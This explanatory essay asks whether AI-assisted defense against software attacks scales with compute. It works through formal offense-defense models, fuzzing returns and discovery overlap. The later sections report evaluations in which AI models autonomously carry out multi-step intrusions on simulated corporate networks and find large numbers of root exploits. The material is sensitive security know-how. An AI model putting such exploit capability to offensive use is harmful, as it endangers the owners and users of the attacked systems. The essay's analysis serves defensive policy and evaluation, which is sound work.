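# Does defensive AI work scale with compute while attacks need only a fixed capability?

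## What is the claim that defense scales with compute and attack does not?

In security research, the offense-defense balance is how much attackers must spend, relative to defenders, to reach a given chance of success. Artificial intelligence (AI) changes what both sides can achieve with the same spending, and researchers disagree about which side gains more. One view is that defenders can turn almost any amount of compute (the computation used to build or run an AI system) into more safety, while an attacker needs a fixed level of skill and gains little from more compute after reaching it. If so, whoever has the most compute should be able to protect people against dangerous abilities that others already have.

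The asymmetry is clearest in software. A hospital that wants to keep intruders out has to check every program it runs, or trust that someone else has, while an intruder needs only one flaw in one of them. In October 2026 OpenAI used AI agents (programs that pursue a goal over many steps on their own) to search for flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on Android phones, cloud servers and supercomputers. The kernel has more than 40 million lines of code, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026). One group of agents narrowed the search to about 7% of the code, and another found 2,308 possible bugs. After testing them, OpenAI counted 948 distinct flaws that would let an ordinary user take full control of the machine. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* puts the cost at $1.2 million. An attacker who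 already had an ordinary account on such a machine would have needed only one of those flaws, and the kernel is just one of the programs a defender has to check.

Defense can involve similar volumes of work outside software. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *To defend against malicious AI* (2025) describes a defensive model that would compare every DNA sequence customers order with a database of pathogen fragments, and another that would monitor a power grid's control systems around the clock.

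### Two claims and an inference

The position combines two claims, either of which could be true without the other. The volume claim is that defensive work keeps improving as defenders add compute. The threshold claim is that an attack needs a certain level of capability and no more.

The volume claim holds only if additional compute keeps catching things that earlier compute missed, either because there is more to examine or because examining the same thing for longer reveals more. A large amount of defensive work isn't enough, because the work can still be finished. If screening a DNA order takes one quick comparison with a list, then a screener who has compared every order gains nothing from more compute.

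In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), Andrew Lohn gives one reason why defenders may be better placed to use large amounts of compute. Defenders can install as much memory and processing power as they can afford, and they can easily scan a gigabyte of their own software for flaws. An intruder in their network risks detection by scanning that gigabyte there or sending it elsewhere. Lohn limits this argument to the parts of the digital environment that the defender controls. It doesn't apply to public programs, which attackers can download and study on their own computers.

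The threshold claim assumes a capability threshold, a level of skill below which an attack fails however often the attacker tries it. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025) says that attackers need only one success while defenders have to guard against everything, and that attackers can rerun or adjust a failed attack at little cost. If rerunning helps, attackers gain from compute too, since each attempt uses some, and their success doesn't depend on skill alone.

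*Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026), a position paper from the research organization RAND, gives the example of someone using AI to design a deadly pathogen, who might need very little compute and could still cause a catastrophe. It also discusses drone swarms and mass surveillance, which do more harm the larger they are, so compute matters to those attackers as well. The claim that attacks need only a fixed capability therefore fits pathogen design much better than drone swarms.

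People infer from the two claims that a lead in compute favors defense, because the defender would have more use than the attacker for another million dollars of compute. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on export controls and national cyber security, draws the related conclusion that defensive leverage goes to the countries that can access, afford and operate the most capable systems.

This inference has a gap, though. The volume claim is about how much defenders improve, but an attacker can succeed as long as defenders miss something. A defender who goes from finding half the flaws in a program to finding 99% of them may still lose to someone who finds one of the rest. Defenders could close the gap by reaching defensive saturation, the point at which they have covered nearly every point of attack and more attacker effort gains little. Failing that, they could still be safe if the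 flaws they miss are too hard for attackers to find. *Tipping the Scales* (Withers, 2025), a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes this second outcome as the most that defenders of complex software can hope for at present.

The inference also depends on the kind of attack. Puri doubts that it carries over to biology, because producing a vaccine and getting it to a population may be much harder, even for public institutions with major compute advantages, than designing and releasing a bioweapon is for an attacker. Most of the defender's work in that case isn't computation.

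### Compute, tokens and models

AI developers use training compute to make a model. They run huge numbers of calculations over text, images or other data to adjust the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. Running the finished model takes inference compute, and every request uses more of it. As a rough rule, training compute determines how skilled a model is, and inference compute determines how much work it does.

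The rule has become less exact recently. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes "inference-time scaling", in which developers let a model use more computing power to generate intermediate steps before its final answer. The gains have been particularly large on complex reasoning tasks in mathematics, software engineering and science. So using more computing power for inference may improve the quality as well as the quantity of work for both defenders and attackers.

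Developers usually measure language-model inference in tokens, which are fragments of words; Withers puts a token at about four characters, or three-quarters of a word. A token budget is the most text that a model may read and write in one attempt. If a line of code averages ten tokens, which is only a guess, the kernel's 40 million lines come to 400 million tokens. A model with a budget of one million tokens would need at least 400 attempts to read each line once, before writing any analysis. Finding a flaw that depends on how two distant pieces of code interact would take more, because the model has to read both pieces in the same attempt.

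A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. Most commercial models are closed, meaning that the developer keeps the parameters (also called weights) private and sells access. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and run it on their own hardware. Swissinfo's *Switzerland’s open AI model could help guard the web* gives OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude as examples of closed models, and Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen as examples of open-weight ones. Swissinfo uses "open-source" for models that also come with their training code and information about their training data, but the weights matter most for security. The developer of a closed model can refuse a request or shut an account, but the developer of an open-weight model has no such control over someone who has already downloaded it.

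### Flaws and exploits

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker could use, and an exploit is working code, or a procedure, that uses it. A system's attack surface is all the points where someone could attack it. For the Linux kernel, that includes the code that handles networks, files and attached devices.

A zero-day is a vulnerability that an attacker knows about and the defender does not. A known vulnerability has already been disclosed or patched but persists on systems nobody has updated. *Who Pays?*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), calls these "N-days", the industry's term. The distinction matters for compute because an attacker has to search for a zero-day, while a known vulnerability has already been found, and a published patch can show an attacker where to look.

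Attackers and defenders search for flaws in much the same way, and CSIS points out that the models that can fix bugs can also exploit them. Once a flaw is found, an attacker needs a working exploit, while a defender has to write a repair that breaks nothing else and then install it on every machine that runs the program. Until that happens, the zero-day has only become a known vulnerability. It is fairly obvious how more compute speeds up writing repairs, but much less obvious how it would help a hospital's IT department install them faster.

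### What a lead in compute can buy

A frontier compute lead means having more AI computation than one's rivals. It can provide a better model, more copies of a model running at once, or an earlier start. People often conflate these advantages, but the volume claim supports some more than others.

A better model comes mostly from training compute, and it may help a defender by finding flaws that a weaker model would miss no matter how long it ran. This advantage depends on the defender's model passing a capability threshold and has little to do with the amount of searching, so a modest number of copies could be enough if they looked in the right places.

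Running more copies of a model takes more inference compute. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, call each running copy a model instance and note that whoever has more compute can run more instances or run them faster. The volume claim is about this advantage, which doesn't require the defender to have a better model than the attacker. With identical models, a defender running ten thousand copies can read far more code in a day than an attacker running ten.

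Defenders get an earlier start when the first developer to reach a capability uses it for defense before anyone else has it. Pilz and his coauthors call the interval before malicious actors get the capability the "critical period". Its length depends partly on the capability lag, the time an open-weight model takes to match a frontier model's capability. Barry estimates this lag at 6 to 7 months for cyber skills in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an analysis for the research institute Epoch AI. How much the head start helps depends on what defenders get done before it ends, which in turn depends on the other two advantages and on how fast people install patches.

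A country with many chips but no leading AI developer could run many copies of an open-weight model without having a better model or an earlier start. A small developer that made a breakthrough would have a better model and an earlier start but could run few copies. So evidence that one of these advantages helps defenders doesn't show that a compute lead in general does.

### After a capability has spread

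While only one company has a dangerous capability, the simplest protection is to withhold it. The company can keep the model closed, refuse dangerous requests and choose its customers, none of which requires any skill from defenders.

That protection can end in several ways. Someone may steal the weights, or the company or a competitor may publish them, which Pilz and his coauthors call irreversible. Other developers may also train their own model with the same ability, because the cost of reaching a given level of performance keeps falling. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test set of photographs, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Heim and Pilz conclude in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities* that capabilities tend to spread even if the leaders never share their models. Puri describes another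 route, in which abilities that once needed a large model appear in models small enough for consumer hardware.

After that, refusing access no longer keeps the capability from anyone determined to have it. Some protections that have little to do with AI remain, since a person with the design of a virus still needs a laboratory, and governments can control equipment and materials. But AI itself protects only to the extent that defenders can do things with it that attackers can't, and if both sides have models of similar skill, the most obvious remaining difference is how much compute they have. If defense does scale with compute and attack does not, a government could let some dangerous capabilities spread and rely on its lead in compute to blunt them. If the claim is false, or true only of certain kinds of attack, the government has to rely much more on preventing or delaying the spread.

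### One premise, two conclusions

Everyone in this debate seems to accept that defenders have to cover more than attackers do, but they disagree about which side that helps. Invented numbers illustrate how the same premise can lead to either answer.

Suppose that a country depends on a million programs and that a thorough check of one program costs $1,000 in inference. A defender with $1 billion can check them all. An attacker with $100,000 can check only a hundred, all of which the defender has already searched with a model at least as good. The attacker may still find a missed flaw by luck, but can't afford to check nearly as many programs as the defender.

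Now suppose that the thorough check costs $100,000. Checking every program would cost $100 billion, so the same $1 billion covers 10,000 programs, or 1% of them. The attacker can afford to check one program and can choose it from the 99% that nobody has checked. Starting with the most important programs helps the defender, but the defender still has to pay for a million checks while the attacker pays for one.

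Pilz and his coauthors suggest that large compute investors may be able to defend against weaker models by using better ones or running more copies, although some fields, such as biotechnology, may favor the attacker too heavily for this to work. Withers warns that if the strongest AI abilities keep requiring heavy spending on inference, defenders may be unable to afford them across their whole attack surface, while attackers can still afford to target part of it.

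In the invented example, the whole difference comes from the price of a thorough check, which depends on how good the check has to be. If a defender can rely on last year's model, the cost of covering everything falls as models of a given skill get cheaper. But if the check has to keep up with the best model any attacker is running, the defender has to keep paying frontier prices for each of a million checks.

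## What do formal models predict when both sides search for the same flaws?

The invented example of a country with a million programs treated each program as either checked or unchecked, but a real search can find some of a program's flaws and miss others. If an attacker and a defender each search the same program for a week, the attacker can use any flaw they found that the defender missed. Formal models of this contest differ mostly in how much they assume the two sides' findings overlap.

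### Garfinkel and Dafoe's model

Later authors mostly build on Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* They describe a conflict with a contest success function, a tool from economics that turns what each side invests into the attacker's expected success:

E[S] = F(A, D)

Here A is the attacker's investment, D is the defender's, and E[S] is the attacker's average success over many repetitions. Success might mean territory captured or the number of zero-days found. The investments can be in dollars or in units of capability. The choice of unit matters for AI because cheaper inference gives both sides more searching for the same money.

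Garfinkel and Dafoe define two measures of the offense-defense balance. Ratio-for-success is the defender's spending divided by the least the attacker could spend to reach a given level of success. If the defender has spent $1 million and the attacker needs $250,000, the ratio is 4. Success-from-a-ratio is how well the attacker does at a given ratio of spending, such as equal amounts. For both measures, a higher number is better for the attacker.

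Both measures can change as the two sides spend more, which some older definitions ruled out. The security scholar Sean Lynn-Jones wrote that the balance is 3:1 if a state must spend $3 million to defeat a state that spends $1 million. This implies that a state must spend $6 million to defeat one that spends $2 million, and that the ratio stays the same at any scale. Garfinkel and Dafoe object that a wall along a whole border is much more than twice as good as a wall along half of it, since an attacker can walk around the half wall. They call it OD-scaling when growing investment on both sides helps the offense at first and the defense later.

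In their model of software, S is the number of zero-days that an attacker acquires over some period. The defender is everyone with an interest in patching the system, treated as one searcher. They make three simplifying assumptions:

- The flaws that one side finds have no relation to the flaws that the other side finds.
- Nobody adds new flaws during the period.
- Each side's finds grow in proportion to its effort until there are none left.

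If N is the total number of flaws, and one unit of effort finds one flaw on average, then

E[S] = min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

The first factor is the number of flaws the attacker finds, which is at most N. The second is the share of all flaws that the defender has missed. Multiplying them is correct only because the two searches are independent, so a defender who has missed 30% of all flaws has also missed, on average, 30% of those the attacker found.

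Garfinkel and Dafoe plot this function for a system with ten flaws. Putting numbers into their formula gives these results (own arithmetic):

| Defender's effort | Expected zero-days if the attacker spends the same | Expected zero-days if the attacker spends a third as much |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 2.1 | 0.7 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 0.83 |
| 7 | 2.1 | 0.7 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |

When each side finds one flaw, there is a nine in ten chance that they are different flaws. When each side finds five, the defender has missed, on average, half of the attacker's. When each side finds all ten, the attacker has none left to use.

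A threefold lead for the defender cuts the attacker's peak from 2.5 zero-days to 0.83, but the peak still comes when the defender has found half of the flaws. More generally, if the defender outspends the attacker by a factor of R, the peak is N/(4R) zero-days, where N is the total number of flaws. With 1,000 flaws, even a tenfold lead leaves the attacker with a peak of 25 zero-days.

Ratio-for-success follows the same curve. Suppose the attacker wants one expected zero-day from the ten flaws. They need about 1.1 units of effort if the defender has used 1, 2 units if the defender has used 5, and 10 units if the defender has used 9. Once the defender has used more than 9, no amount of effort is enough, because even an attacker who finds every flaw can expect fewer than one that the defender has not found.

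Garfinkel and Dafoe apply this to automated tools by treating a better tool as an increase in both sides' effort. In the table, a tool that makes everyone five times as productive raises two equal opponents from effort 1 to 5 and nearly triples the attacker's expected zero-days. Doubling their effort to 10 leaves the attacker with none. The model therefore predicts that AI will help attackers for a while and then help defenders, but it doesn't specify when the shift happens. It's hard to know whether a real program is past the point where attackers benefit most, because that depends on how many flaws remain in it. Andrew Lohn, in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, doubts that it is useful to ask which side the balance favors, and thinks the strategically useful question is whether and how AI will shift it.

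The assumption that nobody adds new flaws is clearly false for software that people still maintain. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, note that even bug fixes can introduce vulnerabilities. Suppose developers add 50 flaws a month and the defender finds 10% of the existing flaws each month. The stock of flaws settles at 500, because at that level the defender finds 50 a month. If the defender doubles the rate to 20%, the stock falls to 250 (own arithmetic, with invented numbers). This is good evidence for one part of the volume claim, since the defender never runs out of useful work. It also means that searching old code never brings the stock to zero. For that, the defender would have to find flaws in new code before releasing it. Garfinkel and Dafoe say the situation would decisively favor defense if defenders could find large majorities of their flaws faster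 than new ones appear.

### When does more spending eventually favor defense?

The shift from offense to defense isn't special to software. Garfinkel and Dafoe give four conditions that are enough to produce it, although it could also happen without them:

- A defender who fully covers one point of attack stops nearly everything there (local defense superiority). In software, this means that a flaw is useless to the attacker once the defender has found it.
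- With enough investment, the defender can fully cover every point (defensive saturation).
- With less investment, the attacker can find at least one point where they are much stronger than the defender (gap exploitation).
- The attack fails if it fails at every point, and achieves something if it succeeds at any one of them (aggregative success).

Their model of a ground invasion meets all four. The attacker concentrates on a few points along a border, while the defender has to spread its army along the whole line. In an example with ten points, the attacker needs twice the defender's strength to break through at any one of them. If the armies are equal, the attacker gains the most when each army is large enough to put the largest useful force at two or three points, and gains nothing once each could do so at five (own arithmetic from their formula). The defender is then safe with half of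 that force at every point, because it has the advantage in each local battle. But in software, a defender who has found half of the flaws has no protection against the other half.

Missile defense is different because it probably doesn't meet the saturation condition. Garfinkel and Dafoe consider a warship that defends itself with interceptor missiles. If the attacker launches A missiles and the defender launches D interceptors, spread evenly, the expected number of hits is

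E[S] = Q × A × (1 − P)^(D/A)

where P is the chance that an interceptor destroys its target and Q is the chance that a missile that gets past the interceptors hits the ship. Suppose that P is 80%, Q is 50%, and the defender fires two interceptors at each missile. Then 4% of the missiles get past, so ten missiles score 0.2 hits on average and a hundred score 2 (own arithmetic). Both sides have spent ten times as much, and the attacker does ten times as well. To reach saturation the defender would need a virtual wall of interceptors around the ship, and Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that this is possible because the interceptors would get in each other's way and destroy one another. They think that saturation is more plausible against drone swarms, since defensive drones can hover in place, coordinate their movements and each destroy several attackers. But they consider it far from certain.

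Some cyber defense may be more like missile defense than like searching a program for flaws. A program has a fixed set of flaws at any given time, so a defender can work through them, but there is no fixed set of attempts to break into a network. If a monitoring system catches each attempt with some probability, an attacker who makes ten times as many attempts gets ten times as many through, unless the defender raises that probability.

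### What if the attacker's effort stays small?

Garfinkel and Dafoe mostly ask what happens when both sides spend more. The claim that an attacker needs only a fixed capability is about a different case, in which the attacker stops at some level of effort and the defender keeps going. Their formula covers this as well. Suppose that a system has 1,000 flaws and that the attacker finds ten of them, chosen at random (own arithmetic):

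| Flaws the defender finds | Expected zero-days for the attacker | Chance that the attacker has at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 5 | 99.9% |
| 800 | 2 | 89% |
| 900 | 1 | 65% |
| 990 | 0.1 | 10% |

A defender who has found 900 of the 1,000 flaws has done ninety times as much work as the attacker and will still probably lose. Each flaw the defender finds lowers the attacker's expected number of zero-days by the same small amount, but an attacker who needs only one is about as well off with two as with five. Almost all of the protection therefore comes from the last 200 flaws. A defender who runs out of money after 500 repairs is about as exposed to this attacker as before.

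Ross Anderson, a computer scientist at Cambridge, made a similar argument with much larger numbers in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001). He supposes that Windows 2000 has a million bugs, each of which would take a tester a billion hours to find on average. Paddy, an Irish Republican Army member with a day job, can test for only 1,000 hours a year. Brian, who must keep Paddy out of the British Army's computers, has the source code, dozens of PhDs and 10 million hours of testing a year.

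In Anderson's example, the attacker, Paddy, finds one bug in a year. Anderson writes that the defender, Brian, finds 100,000 bugs and therefore has a 10% chance of having found Paddy's. This seems to be a slip, since his inputs imply 10,000 bugs and a 1% chance. The correction strengthens his point, because Brian tests for 10,000 times as many hours as Paddy and still misses Paddy's bug 99 times out of 100. Garfinkel and Dafoe's formula gives a matching result of 0.99 expected zero-days when there are a million flaws, the attacker finds one and the defender finds 10,000. Anderson concludes that even a very moderately resourced attacker can break anything large and complex, as long as there are enough bugs that different testers find different ones.

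Anderson considers three things that might reduce the defender's disadvantage. The number of dangerous bugs may be much smaller than the number of bugs. If only 1% of them matter for security, Paddy needs a hundred volunteers to find one a year, which makes his job harder but still far easier than Brian's. One repair might also remove many bugs at once. If half of the dangerous bugs are stack overflows, in which a program writes more data into a piece of memory than it can hold, a new compiler might remove them all. Or the developers could make the security-critical part of the system so small that testers can find every bug in it. The last two options reduce the number of flaws without requiring Brian to search faster. But he is pessimistic about small security-critical parts, because they make applications harder to write and companies compete for application developers.

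### How often do both sides find the same flaw?

Brian's problem depends on every bug being equally hard to find. At the opposite extreme, everyone finds flaws in the same order, from easiest to hardest. If an attacker and a defender each find ten flaws, they find the same ten. In the system with 1,000 flaws, this defender needs ten finds to leave the attacker with nothing, while the defender in the table was still losing after 900. The other 990 flaws don't matter until some attacker searches further than the defender has.

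Most real cases probably fall between unrelated searches and searches in the same order. The outcome depends on the discovery overlap. If the attacker finds A flaws and the defender has also found a share r of them, the attacker expects A × (1 − r) zero-days. When the searches are unrelated, r is the share of all flaws that the defender has found. When they follow the same order, r is 1 once the defender has searched as far as the attacker. Depending on the overlap, the same lead in compute can therefore be nearly useless or completely sufficient.

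Long before AI could find flaws, Rescorla looked for evidence that years of finding and fixing vulnerabilities had made software better (*Is finding security holes a good idea?*). He couldn't rule out that people find vulnerabilities in a given program at a constant rate over long periods. The rate should fall if defenders are using up a small stock of flaws, so a constant rate would suggest that the stock is very large. According to Garfinkel and Dafoe, Rescorla claims that an attacker is unlikely to have found any particular vulnerability that a defender finds, so defensive searching does little to deprive attackers of zero-days. Their own model gives the same result as long as both sides have found only a small part of the total.

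Rescorla's critics thought he underestimated the overlap. Cramer (2004) wrote on the Bugtraq security mailing list that Rescorla had derived a very low chance of rediscovery from the large number of bugs and the small number that people had found. That inference holds only if the bugs are about equally easy to find. In an email exchange about the paper, Thor Lancelot Simon said that, in his extensive experience, the bugs he found were correlated with the bugs others were likely to find. Rescorla (2004) answered that independent rediscovery was an open question that nobody had studied enough.

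RAND's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* later provided some evidence for Rescorla's view. In 2019, Garfinkel and Dafoe called it the most sophisticated analysis of rediscovery so far, but not a conclusive one.

Low rediscovery among human researchers may not carry over to AI. People have different habits and specialties, whereas two copies of the same model given the same program might well look in the same places. Garfinkel and Dafoe suggest that highly optimized tools may find more similar sets of flaws than people do, and they show that more correlation between the two sides' discoveries favors the defender. They don't know if this benefit would outweigh the attacker's early gains from better tools, and suggest collecting data on how much the tools' discoveries overlap. An attacker can also reduce the overlap. If defenders all use the same model, the attacker can use a different one or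 focus on code that the defenders' model is known to handle badly.

### What does a tenfold lead buy?

Garfinkel and Dafoe assume that twice the effort finds twice as many flaws, until none are left. In *Fuzzing*, Böhme and Falk (2020) found much worse returns for fuzzing, a widely used search method that involves feeding a program huge numbers of randomly generated inputs and watching for crashes. They ran two popular fuzzing tools on almost 300 open-source programs, using more than four years of processor time.

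The results for thousands of machines were calculated rather than measured, by dividing the recorded time of each discovery by the number of machines. This assumes that twice as many machines would generate inputs twice as fast. It ignores the overhead of coordinating the machines, so the real returns would be lower.

Their main result is that finding a fixed number of additional flaws in the same time requires multiplying the number of machines. In one of their benchmarks, 25 programs that each contain a known vulnerability, the number of extra vulnerabilities found rose almost linearly with the logarithm of the number of machines. Additional machines help much more with finding the same flaws again. One machine took 5 hours and 40 minutes to expose a set of known vulnerabilities, and by their scaling 512 machines would expose the same set in under a minute.

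Böhme and Falk illustrate this with Google, which was running its fuzzers on about 25,000 machines. Suppose Google has stopped finding new bugs, then moves to 2.5 million machines, a hundredfold increase, and finds five more critical ones. At that rate, a tenfold increase would yield two and a half. If each doubling yielded one bug, a rate they also mention, a tenfold increase would yield a little over three (own arithmetic). At the first rate, an attacker who then used 5 million machines, twice as many as Google, would expect to find about 0.75 of a new bug. Böhme and Falk put the attacker's chance of finding one at about 15% or less, which is lower than their law seems to imply.

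The number of inputs needed to find more bugs rises so steeply because some bugs are far rarer than others. If a random input triggers a given bug with probability p, the chance of finding it with n inputs is 1 − (1 − p)^n. The fuzzer finds common bugs almost immediately, then mostly triggers the same ones again. Böhme and Falk simulated a thousand bugs with widely varying probabilities and got the same logarithmic curve they had measured. They note that the law fails if all bugs are equally likely or if there is only one bug to find.

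This sounds like bad news for defenders, who have to pay exponentially more for each extra bug. But when bugs differ this much, both sides also tend to find the same ones first. Suppose that both sides run the same fuzzer on the same program, and that each bug is half as likely to turn up as the one before it. For each bug, multiply the attacker's chance of finding it by the defender's chance of missing it, and then add up the results. If the defender has k times as many machines, the sum comes to about log₂(1 + 1/k). This isn't in Böhme and Falk's paper, but it follows from their model of fuzzing (own arithmetic):

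| Defender's lead in machines | Expected zero-days for the attacker |
|---|---|
| None (equal machines) | 1 |
| Tenfold | 0.14 |
| Hundredfold | 0.014 |

A defender with a tenfold lead finds only about three more bugs, but the attacker then has at most a one in seven chance of having a zero-day. In the system with 1,000 equally likely flaws, a ninetyfold lead still left the attacker with a 65% chance. When some bugs are easier to find than others, the defender has to search much harder to find more of them, but needs a smaller lead to stay ahead of an attacker who searches in the same way.

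This formula doesn't include the total amount of computing. If both sides buy a hundred times as many machines, the attacker's expected number of zero-days stays the same, as long as there are still plenty of rare bugs to find. The defender never reaches saturation in this case, but it only has to keep its lead, which it must pay for permanently.

The defender's lead also has to hold for each program separately. Suppose a defender has a hundred times as many machines as the attacker, but spreads them evenly over a thousand equally important programs. If the attacker puts every machine on one program, it has ten times as many machines there as the defender, and expects about 3.5 zero-days (own arithmetic). To have a tenfold lead on every program, the defender would need ten thousand times as many machines as this attacker. So having a lot of code to defend can cancel out a very large lead,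 even in a model that is quite favorable to defense.

It isn't clear that these results apply to AI models that read code, since Böhme and Falk studied only random inputs. Even for fuzzing, they conclude that people should build smarter fuzzers instead of buying more machines. A practitioner they quote says that a fuzzer that knows the grammar of a program's inputs covers more code with a fraction of the computing. A better tool triggers rare bugs more often. If the attacker has the better tool, a bug that the defender's machines would take centuries to trigger might take the attacker an afternoon, and extra machines would help the defender little. The calculation of a tenfold lead therefore applies when both sides use the same tool, and is much less informative about an attacker whose tool finds different bugs.

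### What if there are many defenders?

Garfinkel and Dafoe treat everyone who wants to patch a system as a single defender. This is reasonable if the defenders' efforts add up, but often they don't. Economists distinguish between total-effort protection, which depends on everyone's combined effort, and weakest-link protection, which depends on whoever does least. Jack Hirshleifer drew this distinction for public goods, and Hal Varian applied it to the reliability of computer systems.

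The success of a search for flaws in shared code depends mostly on total effort. If Google finds a flaw in a widely used library, a hospital that uses the library benefits without searching for it. Writing the code is closer to a weakest-link problem, since one careless programmer can introduce a flaw that compromises the whole program. Anderson and Moore, in *The Economics of Information Security*, list how best to divide effort between programmers and testers among the questions the field can help answer.

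Installing repairs is also close to a weakest-link problem when organizations are connected. For example, a hundred organizations might share a network where a break-in at any one of them gives the attacker access to the data they all share. If each one independently has a 99% chance of keeping the attacker out, the chance that they all do is about 37%. Making one of them impossible to break into raises that chance by less than half a percentage point (own arithmetic). A single organization's lead in compute therefore helps very little here, unless it can use the compute to protect the others.

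In the model, a flaw is useless to the attacker once the defender has found it, but this holds only if everyone who runs the software also installs the repair. Murphy and Stone think most organizations don't meet this condition. They write that reasoning about how offense and defense scale presumes that defenders take the risk seriously and can invest quickly enough to matter, which they believe is true of companies like Google but only a small percentage of firms. They cite a UK government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks of release. They also say that papers after Garfinkel and Dafoe have mostly compared what attackers and defenders could gain from AI, without asking how likely firms are to make the investment.

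Many firms that don't invest in security may have been making a reasonable choice. Murphy and Stone argue that attacks used to need skilled people at many steps, and there were too few of them to attack every vulnerable company, so a firm could neglect its security and probably avoid harm. AI makes each additional attack cheaper, which removes much of that protection. Murphy and Stone expect many of these firms to spend more only after suffering substantial damage.

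Firms also have little reason to pay for security that benefits someone else. Anderson cites Varian's example of computer users who might happily spend $100 on antivirus software to protect themselves, but are unlikely to spend even $1 to stop attackers from using their machines against Amazon or Microsoft. Varian proposed making network operators bear the cost of attacks that come from their networks, so that they would press their users to install protection or supply it themselves.

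## Does finding flaws take more compute or a better model?

Running a fuzzer on more machines mostly produces more random inputs. A language model reads the code, so a defender can spend money either on more runs or on a model that understands the code better. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which was so good at finding and exploiting flaws that the company gave access only to selected makers of critical software. Drew Breunig, in *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*, took it as a sign that security now depends on using more tokens than the attacker. Salvatore Sanfilippo, who created the Redis database and writes as antirez, replied that extra runs of a weak model soon stop helping and that the side with the better model will win.

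### The proof-of-work argument

Breunig started from a test by the AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body that evaluates advanced models. Mythos Preview and several other models attacked a simulated company network with a limit of 100 million tokens per attempt, and they were still making progress when they reached it. Breunig added that finding exploits suits heavy token use because the search is clearly defined and it's easy to check whether an exploit works. He concluded that if attackers can always make more progress by using more tokens, defenders have to find the exploits first, so hardening a system takes more tokens than attackers will use to exploit it.

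Finding flaws has been compared to proof of work, the method Bitcoin uses to decide who adds the next block of transactions. Computers guess numbers until one produces a result with a required pattern. Every guess is equally likely to succeed, so whoever makes the most guesses wins most often.

Breunig concluded from this that open-source libraries could become safer than code a company writes for itself, because many companies can pool their tokens to secure a shared library. He conceded that popular libraries also attract more spending by attackers. He also expected developers to add a hardening phase after writing and reviewing code, in which AI agents look for exploits until the budget runs out.

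Even if Breunig is right about how the search works, spending slightly more than the attacker wouldn't be enough. In the fuzzing model from the previous section, if the defender runs twice as many machines as the attacker on the same program, the attacker still ends up with about 0.58 zero-days on average, compared with 0.14 if the defender runs ten times as many (own arithmetic).

### Why extra runs might stop helping

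As antirez points out, enough guesses in proof of work will eventually produce a winning number. He thinks finding bugs is different because, although each run of a language model takes a somewhat different path through the code, there are only so many meaningfully different paths. Once the model has tried them all, more runs repeat earlier ones, and finding more bugs takes a more intelligent model.

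If the runs are independent, the fuzzing formula from the previous section applies here too, with p as the chance that one run of the model finds a particular flaw.

If each run has a one in a thousand chance of finding a flaw, a thousand runs find it 63% of the time and five thousand runs find it 99% of the time. If the chance is zero, no number of runs will find it. Breunig's argument works for any flaw where the chance is small but above zero. antirez claims that for some flaws the chance is zero for weaker models, which would mean the capability threshold depends on the flaw as well as the attacker.

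If he is right, running thousands of copies of a model helps much less than having a better one. He says the winners will be those with better models and faster access to them.

### What observation would separate the two views?

To test whether more compute can make up for a less capable model, a tester could run one model on the same code repeatedly and count the distinct confirmed flaws as the number of runs grows, then give a weaker model the same budget. Compute can make up the difference if the weaker model catches up, but not if it levels off while the stronger one keeps finding flaws.

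A small test can't reliably distinguish a small chance of finding a flaw from no chance. A model with a one-in-four chance of finding a flaw on each run will miss it in eight straight runs about 10% of the time.

An average score also doesn't show whether more attempts would help. Suppose a model solves 5% of a set of tasks with 2 million tokens per task. If it has a 5% chance on every task, 25 attempts at each would solve about 72% of them. If it solves the same 5% of tasks every time and never solves the rest, 25 attempts would still solve only 5% (own arithmetic).

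Breunig and antirez also have different uses of tokens in mind, so both could be right about the kind they describe. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a July 2026 briefing, distinguishes between one long attempt, in which an agent can explore and correct its mistakes, and several shorter attempts that each start afresh. Breunig's evidence comes from long attempts. The objection about exhausted paths applies most clearly to fresh starts, since an agent that continues can build on what it has learned.

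### AISI's simulated network attack

The simulated network, which AISI calls "The Last Ones", has about 20 machines. The attack takes 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours for it. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview finished the attack in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, came second with an average of 16 steps and never finished.

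Later models did better with the same budget. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that by May a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished six of ten attempts. That version was also the first model to complete "Cooling Tower", AISI's simulation of an attack on an industrial control system, succeeding in three of ten attempts. In July, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) and AISI reported that the best publicly released closed models finished "The Last Ones" in six and seven of ten attempts. The most capable US models averaged 28.5 steps.

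Breunig was right that the strongest models got further the more tokens they used. No model that AISI tested could finish the attack with fewer than 30 million tokens. In a paper on its simulated networks that predates the Mythos Preview results, AISI reported that raising the budget tenfold, from 10 million to 100 million tokens, increased progress by up to 59%, so progress grew much more slowly than token use.

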